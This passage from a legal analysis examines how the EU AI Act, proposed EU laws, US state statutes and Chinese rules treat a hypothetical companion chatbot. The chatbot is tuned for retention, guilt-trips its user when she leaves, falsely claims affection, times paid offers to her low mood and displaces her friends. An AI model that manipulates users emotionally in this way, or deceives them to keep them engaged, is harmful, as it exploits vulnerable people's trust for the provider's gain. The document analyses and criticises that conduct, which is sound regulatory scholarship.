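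### The three kinds of technique

The Commission's original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This history favours reading the ban to cover more than hidden images and sounds, which chatbots do not usually use to persuade people.

The Act does not define subliminal techniques. In paragraphs 64 and 65, the European Commission describes them as working beyond the threshold of awareness, often through sights, sounds or touch too brief or faint to notice. Its examples include text flashed during a video and speech masked by other noise. The chatbot's guilt message is an ordinary sentence that the woman reads and understands, and the offer of the expensive plan is just as visible, so it is hard to call either subliminal.

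A more ambitious argument is that the offer is subliminal because she does not know that her low mood triggered it. Paragraph 65 also refers to influence that works in ways a person remains unaware of, and one of the Commission's examples is a system that alters users' sense of time and so causes impatience and dependence. But the Act requires the technique to operate "beyond a person's consciousness". If it were enough that people did not know how a visible message had been chosen for them, much online advertising would count as subliminal.

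Purposefully manipulative techniques are a much better fit. Paragraph 67 defines them as techniques designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. Paragraph 68 gives the example of a system that uses an individual's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. The guilt message uses her attachment to make leaving feel unkind, and the offer arrives when she is probably easier to persuade.

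The word "purposefully" may not exclude a chatbot that no engineer told to behave this way, because the Commission accepts in paragraph 69 that a system can learn manipulation from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

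She may also recognise that the message is meant to make her feel guilty. The manipulation ban could still apply, because recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The ban protects free choice, and people can give in to pressure they recognise, as many do when a relative makes them feel guilty. Excluding such techniques would also let a company avoid the ban by making its manipulation obvious.

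A recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot create a prohibition by itself. Inability to resist is also a demanding standard. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment wrote little after a plea of this kind, which suggests most could leave without much trouble. But they had not spent six months confiding in the chatbot, as she had, so the result may not apply to her.

Paragraph 70 of the Guidelines says that deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their choices. The guilt message is false if it describes feelings the chatbot does not have, though the company could again reply that she knows she is talking to a machine. Paragraph 72 suggests that the ban is more likely to apply when a company has not disclosed that its chatbot is an AI, but its footnote adds that people can sometimes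 be deceived even when they have been told.

The company might compare the chatbot's claims to hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces by accident. The Commission generally leaves hallucinations outside the ban if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health. The comparison is weak for this product because the company tuned it for retention, so a false claim may recur because it keeps subscribers rather than by accident.

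For the mood-timed offer, the argument would again be that the company misled her by not telling her that her mood triggered it. Paragraph 79 supports this argument because it includes the AI system's possible effects on a person's behaviour among the things she needs to understand to make an informed decision. In paragraph 80, the Commission also borrows the principle from EU consumer law that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way.

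An authority can consider several techniques together. Paragraphs 74 and 75 cover combinations, and describe how emotional manipulation can make people less likely to question false information. This plausibly describes conduct (c), where the user's dependence on the chatbot makes her believe its expressions of affection a little more, and believing them deepens her dependence.

### The Commission's examples of companions and hidden inference

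In paragraph 88, the European Commission describes a companion app that imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence what its users feel and think. Users become emotionally dependent on the app, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to significant harms such as suicidal behaviour. The example does not depend on a purchase or a hidden image. Those who think the manipulation ban already applies to companion chatbots can cite this paragraph as evidence that the Commission agrees.

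However, the paragraph appears in a discussion of psychological harm, and the Commission says elsewhere that its examples are only indicative, so it is not a finding that companion apps are illegal. Paragraph 134 describes a similar companion app that the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm. That app also has human-like features and uses emotion-sensing technology to be more appealing and engaging. It falls outside the ban because it does not use other manipulative or deceptive practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment and dependency.

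The two apps therefore differ in what happens to their users and in whether the company uses manipulation to cause it. Warmth, a human-like voice and a user who enjoys long conversations are not enough for a ban to apply. The example assistant is closer to the harmful app, since it tries to make its user feel guilty when she says goodbye and becomes a substitute for her friends. But the Commission does not explain how to tell a strong attachment from an unhealthy one, and most disputes about real products would probably depend on that distinction.

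The Guidelines are more specific about children. Paragraph 116 describes a system that simulates human emotional responses and can exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways that foster unhealthy attachment, manipulate the time they spend with it and distort their understanding of real relationships. The Commission lists anxiety, dependency and hampered social development among the possible results. If the user in our example were fourteen, an authority could rely on the exploitation ban without proving that the chatbot had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach when the harm to children and other protected groups is uncertain (paragraph 115).

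The Commission gives the example of a banned therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to influence them to buy expensive medical products. The analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu relies on this example to argue that a chatbot that exploited young people's vulnerability to push them into harmful behaviour would probably break the same ban. This reasoning is persuasive for the groups that the article names, but it does not extend to every distressed adult.

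The mood-timed offer closely matches an example in paragraph 129 of the Guidelines. In that example, an emotion recognition system used in targeted advertising secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation to the detriment of consumers. Paragraph 82 gives a related example of a chatbot designed to exploit emotional dependency or other vulnerabilities in advertisements to push people into very harmful financial decisions.

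Paragraph 129 explains where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which helps with the second condition, but the offer still has to distort her decision and cause significant harm. The Commission's example also refers to an "emotion recognition system", which the Act defines by its use of biometric data, while our chatbot works from typed messages. This difference should not matter much, because the manipulation ban does not distinguish between typed words and faces, and the objection to hidden inference is the same for both.

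The most convincing case against the example assistant would rest on its conduct over the whole six months. The chatbot repeatedly used guilt to keep her talking, falsely claimed to feel affection, and took the place of people who might have helped her. The company had tuned it to keep subscribers and, let us suppose, had never tested whether it made them dependent. If she then developed severe depression and evidence linked it to the chatbot, the Guidelines would support finding that the company had broken the manipulation ban. If the chatbot had only made her feel guilty about saying goodbye a few times and she had upgraded her plan once, the case would probably fail for lack of significant harm.

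### Lawful persuasion

The Act does not prohibit persuasion, even when it appeals to feelings. The European Commission, in paragraph 128, describes lawful persuasion as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. The persuader gives relevant and accurate information, explains what the system is for, and lets people evaluate what they are told. Manipulation mostly works covertly and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

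Who benefits also matters. According to paragraph 129, manipulation often serves the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion aims to align both parties' interests. The Commission accepts, for example, that a company may analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better. An assistant that slows down for a confused caller would be lawful, even if the company also earned more from satisfied customers.

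Consent can change the assessment. In paragraph 130, the Commission gives the example of a language-learning system that openly uses subliminal techniques on users who have freely agreed to them. By this reasoning, the chatbot company could ask the woman whether she wanted product recommendations based on her mood, and explain what that meant. If she understood and agreed, the offer would look much more like persuasion. A sentence in the terms of service would be weaker evidence of consent, because she has to be aware of the influence and free to refuse it.

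Disclosure would help the company less with the guilt messages. A notice such as "this assistant may express sadness when you leave" does not make it easier for an attached user to leave, and recital 29 covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. The company would have to show that the user could still choose freely, perhaps because she could switch these messages off.

Compliance with other laws also counts in a company's favour. Paragraph 131 mentions the GDPR's requirements for transparency and, where consent is necessary, for free and informed consent. A company that meets these requirements is more likely to be persuading people lawfully, while evading them to influence people is probably manipulation. Paragraph 133 adds that advertising is not manipulative in itself.

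In paragraph 57, the European Commission states that the Article 5 bans should be interpreted narrowly, because breaches of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and attract the highest fines. Companies will cite this paragraph in almost any dispute. It weakens the more adventurous arguments, such as the claim that a visible offer is subliminal. Conduct that plainly meets the conditions is still banned, and paragraph 93 says that the Act's aim of a high level of protection calls for considering indirect harms as well as immediate ones. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and that parts of it are highly subjective. That seems right, and it makes the outcome of a first case hard to predict.

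### The separate rules on emotion recognition

The AI Act also regulates systems that infer emotions, whether or not they manipulate anyone. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, the Act counts this data as biometric even if it cannot be used to identify the person.

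In paragraph 251, the European Commission says that a system uses biometric data if it infers emotion from the way a person types, but not if it infers emotion from the content of the text. The example assistant therefore appears to fall outside these rules. It would come within the definition if it inferred the user's loneliness from her typing rhythm or her voice.

The definition of emotion recognition produces some odd results. According to paragraph 249, noticing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so a voice assistant that infers sadness is recognising an emotion, but one that infers only tiredness is not. The definition is also harder to apply to voice models without a labelled emotion feature, because their makers can deny that the models are meant to infer emotions. A footnote to paragraph 242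 suggests that the capability to infer emotions may be enough when a company places a system on the market.

Article 5(1)(f) bans the use of AI to infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not mention biometric data, so it could be read to cover emotions inferred from other data. The Commission rejects that reading in paragraph 245 of its guidelines, to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

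This ban would not help the woman even if she spoke to the chatbot aloud, because she uses it at home. In the Commission's examples, a call centre may use voice recognition to track anger in its customers but not in its employees. Similarly, a language app that recognises emotions is lawful when someone chooses to use it at home, but prohibited when a school requires students to use it.

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but the duties attached to that category, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, do not apply yet. Article 50(3) requires a company that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50's duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises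 transparency rules for AI generated content*, a law firm's summary, says that Article 50 requires transparency but does not restrict what companies may use AI for. A voice companion could therefore tell its user that it was reading her emotions and continue to do so, unless another law prevented it.

The duty to inform falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A company running its own chatbot service probably qualifies. But it could argue that the subscriber, rather than the company, uses the system, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

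Article 50 also requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers text-only chatbots. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's account of the Commission's transparency guidance, one notice at the start of a conversation may not be enough for people who are in distress or at risk of becoming attached, and they may need continued reminders. Even with such reminders, our user would not learn that the machine is choosing its offers based on her mood.

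### The amended text, the dates and the fines

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts and shows no change to the bans on manipulation, exploitation, and inferring emotions at work and in education. The definitions of biometric data and emotion recognition systems are also the same. Lawmakers added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that produce sexual material depicting identifiable people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. These have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

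The amendments did postpone the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes biometric systems, among them emotion recognition. Until then, a company that infers emotions from its customers' voices must tell them it is doing so, but need not meet the high-risk requirements.

The manipulation and exploitation bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's penalty rules followed on 2 August 2025, so for six months a company could break the bans without risking a fine under the Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

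Many companion apps come from much smaller companies, and for small and medium-sized firms Article 99 sets the maximum fine at the lower of the two amounts. A chatbot company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. According to White & Case, the 2026 amendments extended relief measures, including reduced penalties, to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps.

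## The view that the old tests miss these systems, and the rules proposed instead

People who think both consumer law and the AI Act fall short usually start from conduct (c), the six months in which the chatbot replaced the woman's friends. Under either law, an authority has to connect something the company did to a consequence. These critics argue that an emotion-adaptive assistant influences users through a relationship in which almost every message would look harmless to an outsider.

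### Harmless messages that add up

Roeingh illustrates this with a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. When the child feels misunderstood, it encourages them to come back and talk. None of this is alarming in a single conversation, but over weeks or months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people. Roeingh concludes that regulators have to look at how the interaction develops as well as at what the AI says.

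The woman in our example shows why the older tests have trouble with this. If an authority examines one of the 180 evenings, the chatbot's message that night may have kept her talking for five minutes, which is hardly a serious distortion or a serious harm. The same is true of each of the other 179. If the authority examines all six months together, the harm may be serious, but no particular message caused it, and the company can offer many other reasons why a lonely person saw less of her friends.

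The critics disagree about where the law fails. Joshua Krook, in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent those from prolonged conversations. Krook worries most about a feedback loop in which a chatbot reinforces someone's low mood over weeks, months or years. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) refers to the AI Act's "feeble safeguards" in the heading of its section on manipulation and dependency.

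Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), writing about digital services in general, trace manipulative and addictive design to the business model. A company that earns money from engagement always has a reason to look for ways to prolong it, and it knows far more about its users than they know about it. If that is right, banning techniques one at a time will achieve little, because the company can switch to new ones.

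Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, makes a more modest claim in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She concedes that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but complains that regulators have had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments and that the practices have spread anyway. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, say only that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions, though the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR may apply to them.

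If Domínguez de Olazábal is right, lawmakers mainly need rules whose violations are quicker to prove, but if Krook is right, they need rules about the relationship itself.

The critics' case about the wording of the law is weaker than it first appears. Article 5 of the AI Act does not require an authority to single out one message, recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate, and the Commission's own example of a harmful companion app describes a gradual process. Roeingh is right that the AI Act was not written for relationships with chatbots, but Congress did not have websites in mind when it passed the FTC Act either. The critics have a stronger case about proof. An authority would have to show that months of ordinary conversation changed someone's behaviour and that the change caused significant harm, and new rules could remove one or both of those requirements.

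### The EU KIDS Act

The most direct attempt is the EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. It covers social media, video-sharing platforms, online games and AI chatbots, among other services. Under the proposal, social media platforms could not offer accounts to children under 13, and those between 13 and 15 could use only "mini accounts" created by their guardians and limited to an hour a day, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

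Galissaire (2026) points out in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that the Commission chose a different approach for chatbots, which would regulate how they behave toward minors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to play the part of "human friends" to young users, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

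The first rule in Article 14, the central provision, requires providers of AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This wording drops most of what makes the AI Act's bans hard to apply. Because the rule aims to prevent dependency itself, an authority would not have to identify a decision the child would otherwise not have taken, or show that she suffered significant harm. It would not have to prove intent either, since the test is a design's likely effect.

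Providers would also have to assess the risks before releasing a product and keep monitoring them afterwards. Monitoring matters because a dependency that takes months to form is unlikely to show up in tests before release. Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring, which is a significant exception in a market with many small companion apps.

The second rule in Article 14 would, by default, bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis derived from it, in later ones. The reason given in Recital 32 is that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Without memory, a chatbot could not ask about an argument the child mentioned the day before, and it would feel less like someone who knows the child.

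But memory can also protect a child. If she said last night that she wanted to kill herself, a chatbot with no record of it may treat today's vague message as an ordinary bad mood. The proposal therefore allows reuse where it is necessary for safety. This exception requires the system to store the conversation, or at least some record of the danger, so the rule limits how a company uses what a child confides more than what it keeps.

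Further restrictions would apply to chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games. Companies could not switch them on automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and would have to make opting out easy.

If the user in our example were fourteen, Article 14 would fit conduct (c) well. It would probably also cover the guilt in conduct (a), because Roeingh lists a chatbot that gets upset when a child leaves among the signs that use is turning into reliance. It would fit the mood-timed offer in conduct (b) less well, because a chatbot can infer a low mood from tonight's messages without memory, and one sales offer does not simulate a relationship.

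Roeingh sees a potential gap in Article 14, because it does not expressly address how companies train their models, and relationship-like behaviour can come from training. The gap may be small in practice, because the duty covers "system behaviours". A company could hardly defend a chatbot that clings to users by saying that the behaviour came from training.

The age limit on this protection is a bigger restriction, and the woman in our example is an adult. She might benefit indirectly if the company redesigned the chatbot for everyone, which is cheaper than running two versions. But the KIDS Act would not stop a company that reliably kept minors out from making adults feel guilty for leaving.

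Children's use of these products explains the priority. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents for the think tank interface. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 per cent said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents estimated 26 per cent. Galissaire reports that 14 per cent of users that age said they confided in it.

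The figures also support covering general assistants. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that flattery and conversations engineered to prolong use appear in these assistants as well as in apps sold as girlfriends, and that teenagers mostly use AI as a confidant. Article 14 imposes the same duties on both kinds of product, so a company could not avoid them by calling its companion an assistant.

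### The Digital Fairness Act

Adults would have to rely on the proposed Digital Fairness Act. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission accepts part of the critics' argument, saying that the UCPD predates the attention economy, personalisation and digital subscriptions. But the proposal adds to the directive's substantive rules without replacing them, so material distortion remains the basic test for adults.

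Two changes to the inherited rules could still matter a good deal. Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, the kind of consumer decision that the law protects. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of how the UCPD had come to be interpreted. The clarification is valuable for conduct (a) because the company could no longer say that a longer chat involves no decision about the product, although an authority would still have to show that the guilt distorted her choice to stay.

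The other change is in Article 5(3), on vulnerable consumers. The UCPD refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new text replaces infirmity with disability and adds specific misfortunes or other circumstances serious enough to impair a person's judgment, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable is apparently no longer enough. Both are right about the wording, which covers more kinds of vulnerability but sets a high threshold for them. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but ordinary loneliness late at night might not.

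Article 10, which opens the proposal's new chapter on digital fairness, is a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The language comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but this version applies to every trader with an online interface, including one that sells private chats. The company might argue that "interface" covers only screens and buttons, not sentences. That would be a strange result for a product its users operate by talking, but the question is open.

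Annex I would add a blacklist of ten dark patterns that would be unlawful in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts would be useful against a cancellation chatbot that keeps asking the customer to reconsider. The Commission could extend the list by itself through delegated acts, whereas the UCPD's list can change only through full legislation.

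Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies could keep these features but, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, would largely have to let users turn them off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

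The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximising features by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features, though people who answer consultations are not a representative sample. The default probably matters more than whether users can turn the features off. If they were on by default, the woman in our example would have to decide that her confidant was bad for her and then find a setting that made it less affectionate.

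Anyone can check whether an off switch exists, which is an advantage over the older tests. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach of any duty in the new chapter is automatically unfair, so an authority that found no switch would not also have to prove that the feature distorted anyone's decisions. Article 29, an anti-circumvention rule, also prohibits conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter. That rule would seem to apply if a user asked the chatbot to turn the feature off and it begged her not to.

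Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will treat the switch as a defence. A feature could satisfy Article 17 and still be manipulative under Article 10, and she wants the text to make that clear.

The proposal is surprisingly weak against the mood-timed offer. Article 12 prohibits advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health data. Article 13 prohibits personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The woman is an adult, a record of loneliness may not count as health data, and she pays the same price as everyone else because the company has personalised only the timing of the offer.

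The impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 omits this ban, which would have described conduct (b) almost exactly. Without it, an authority would have to rely on Article 10 or the general clause and prove material distortion.

The proposal also has rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, including shopping agents, as Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These rules would be relevant if a companion started buying things for its user, which the example assistant does not do.

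The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. It has also proposed giving itself powers to enforce consumer law directly in some cross-border cases. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so even if the Parliament and the Council agree quickly, it would not help anyone for at least a year.

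### State laws in the United States

American states have moved faster, mostly with narrower rules. California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. Operators must also have, and publish details of, a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referrals to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must take measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

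People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This remedy is strong, but it doesn't cover much of what the example assistant does. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The law would therefore entitle the woman to a crisis referral if she mentioned suicide, but it wouldn't specifically prohibit the assistant from making her feel guilty for saying goodbye.

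New York's first AI companion law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, protects both adults and minors. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed another bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026.

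Washington State's House Bill 2225 is closer to what the critics want. From 1 January 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. The techniques listed in the bill include simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the product less or delete an account. The bill also lists encouraging isolation from family and friends, and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

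That list covers conduct (a) almost word for word, and much of (c). An investigator could check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit, without measuring whether anyone became dependent. The list is also easier for an engineer to follow than a ban on designs likely to create dependency. But a company can get around it by inventing a technique not on it, and the protection again covers only minors.

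One count put the number of state laws at twelve by September 2026. The three described here all rely on notices and crisis protocols, which are easy to check but mostly address two dangers, mistaking a machine for a person and getting no help in an emergency. The example assistant could meet both requirements and still do everything described in (a), (b) and (c).

### China's duty to watch for dependence

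China has intervened more in what its regulators call human-like interactive services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures in December 2025, and a final version took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or make them addicted. It also banned using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, and did not limit these protections to minors.

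Two of the draft's duties are directly relevant to our example. Companionship services had to give users an easy way to leave and could not obstruct those who tried, which would directly address the guilt messages. Providers also had to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction.

The monitoring duty would require companies to infer users' emotions, the practice that worries European and American critics. The requirement has some logic, since a company that can tell when loneliness makes a user likely to buy can also tell when she is lonely enough to need help. But the duty would give every provider a reason to build a detailed emotional record of its users, which it could later use to time offers to their moods. The duty would need strict limits on other uses of the data and an outside body able to check that providers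 follow them.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who it protects | What an authority must show | Intent or harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Minors | A simulated relationship likely to create emotional dependency, or barred reuse of earlier chats | Neither; likely dependency is enough | Proposed September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | All consumers | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort behaviour, or a blacklisted pattern | Neither | Proposed November 2026; would apply 12 months after entry into force |
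| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | All consumers | Mainly, no off switch for an addictive feature | Neither | As above |
| California, SB 243 | All users; extra duties for known minors | A missing notice, protocol or safeguard | No intent; private claims need an injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, first companion law | All users | A missing notice or crisis protocol | Neither | In force since November 2025 |
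| Washington, HB 2225, engagement rules | Minors | No reasonable measures against manipulative techniques | No proof of harm; some techniques depend on what a message is designed to do | Applies from January 2027 |
| China, December 2025 draft | All users; extra duties for minors and older people | A banned design goal or practice, or failure to monitor and intervene | Design goals matter for some bans | Final version in force since July 2026 |

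In the EU and the three American states, the rules that most directly target emotional dependence protect minors. Adults mainly get notices, crisis protocols and, if the Digital Fairness Act passes, an off switch. Lawmakers are generally more willing to restrict what children may use, and adults who want an affectionate chatbot have a reasonable claim to one. But adults can also be lonely, and they are more able than children to pay for these products.

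### Objections to the new rules

A common complaint is that "dependency" is too vague to be a legal standard, and Roeingh, who supports regulating users' relationships with chatbots, shares this concern. A teenager may return to a chatbot every day and find comfort in it without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would have to predict which designs turn attachment into dependency, with little to guide them.

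The older tests are not much clearer, though. The Commission already relies on "unhealthy attachment" to separate lawful companion apps from prohibited ones, and lawyers have argued for decades about who the average consumer is. Lawmakers could also combine a general standard like Article 14's with a list of examples like Washington's. Companies would then know that their chatbots may not make users feel guilty for leaving, and the general standard would cover new tactics not on the list.

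Another objection is that the rules would take away features that help people. A shy fifteen-year-old practising difficult conversations benefits from a chatbot that remembers how the last one went, and the safety exception might not cover that. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument in October 2025 when he vetoed a second California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Newsom warned that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors.

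The objection is stronger against AB 1064 than against the KIDS Act, which leaves companions available to minors and restricts how they are designed. The Commission has probably gone too far on memory. It could let a teenager choose to have the chatbot remember her homework or rehearsals while barring the company from using what she confides to keep her talking. That rule would be harder to enforce than a general limit, which may be why the proposal does not include it.

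A rule that protects only minors works only if the company knows which users are minors, and finding out can mean collecting identity documents or facial scans from everyone, including adults who want to discuss private matters anonymously. California avoids some of this by imposing its extra duties only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, but this also gives companies a reason not to find out. The Digital Fairness Act's rules on advertising and pricing similarly do not require traders to process more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that this makes the rules narrower than they look. Protecting everyone would remove the need for age checks. For example, a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye could cover adults with little downside, since few people would miss the practice.

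Industry's main objection in Europe is that new rules would duplicate existing law. Apple, Google, TikTok and others joined the trade associations in telling the Commission that existing law is enough, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC. EPC grants that the argument is superficially appealing and that individually reasonable laws can interact badly. A companion app for teenagers could eventually face the AI Act, the KIDS Act, the Digital Fairness Act and the GDPR at once, with different authorities applying different tests to the same sentence from the app.

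Overlap between existing law and the proposed rules is a good reason to coordinate them, but it does not show that existing law is sufficient. If existing law already prohibits a practice, a clear ban adds little burden for honest companies and spares authorities a long argument about distortion. Existing law may not cover a chatbot that gradually displaces a user's friends, and if it doesn't, a new rule would involve less duplication.

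In the United States, this complaint is about differences between state laws. States define a companion differently and require different notices and remedies, which a company operating nationally has to reconcile, and the cost is hardest on small developers. A company can often follow the strictest state's rules on notices or crisis protocols everywhere, but rules about how a chatbot may express affection are harder to harmonise because they affect the product itself.

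A federal law could solve the problem or remove state protections. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft federal legislation that would override those laws, except the ones on child safety. If Congress followed that plan, rules such as Washington's ban on guilt-tripping minors could survive, but a state that extended the ban to adults might lose that extension.

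## Intent: must anyone have meant to manipulate?

The company tuned the example assistant to keep subscribers, and as a result the assistant made its user feel guilty. No engineer told it to do this, so the company's obvious defence is that nobody there meant to manipulate anyone. Whether this defence works depends on whether the law requires that a person intended to manipulate, that the technique itself was "purposefully" manipulative, or only that the system distorted what people did.

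An intent to manipulate can exist without a manipulative effect, and vice versa. A manager might order guilt-laden farewells that users laugh at. A model might learn, without any such order, a phrase that reliably keeps lonely people talking. Consumer law is mostly concerned with effects. The AI Act's manipulation ban is harder to place because it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

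### "Purposefully", and "objective or effect"

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. "Purposefully" describes the technique, while "objective or effect" describes the distortion. On a quick reading, the provision seems both to require a purpose and to make it optional.

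One way to reconcile the two is to require that a person chose a manipulative technique, but not that they wanted it to change anyone's decision. A marketing team that scripted guilt-inducing farewells to give the chatbot some personality would then fall under the ban if the messages distorted users' behaviour, but a company whose model learned the same farewells in training would not.

The European Commission reads the ban more broadly and includes manipulation that a system learns without anyone asking it to. It says the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, because the Act defines AI systems to include those with implicit objectives that nobody programmed (paragraph 82). A provider's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient for this part of the test but not necessary (paragraph 83). The Commission also separates this objective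 from the product's "intended purpose", so a company cannot escape the ban merely by advertising its product as a friendly companion.

Krook thinks "purposefully" still sets an exceptionally high bar, and tests the term on the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blamed the chatbot. Krook suggests that the company directly intended to make an engaging, friendly product and indirectly intended to hold users' attention, and that a user's death serves neither aim.

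Jeremy Bentham illustrated indirect intent with a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit the king, and so indirectly intends the king's death. Krook also describes a weaker standard, reasonable foreseeability, and argues that the AI Act uses it in place of ordinary intention. Krook calls the result circular because a developer who could have foreseen an outcome counts as having intended it.

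Krook's analysis relies partly on the Parliament's 2023 draft and summarises the ban as covering the objective of distorting behaviour, leaving out the effect. The problem with the Eliza case is also smaller in our example. Eliza's maker gained nothing from a user's death, whereas a user who feels too guilty to leave helps the company meet a retention target. The company need not have wanted her to become isolated, because the ban does not require an intention to cause harm.

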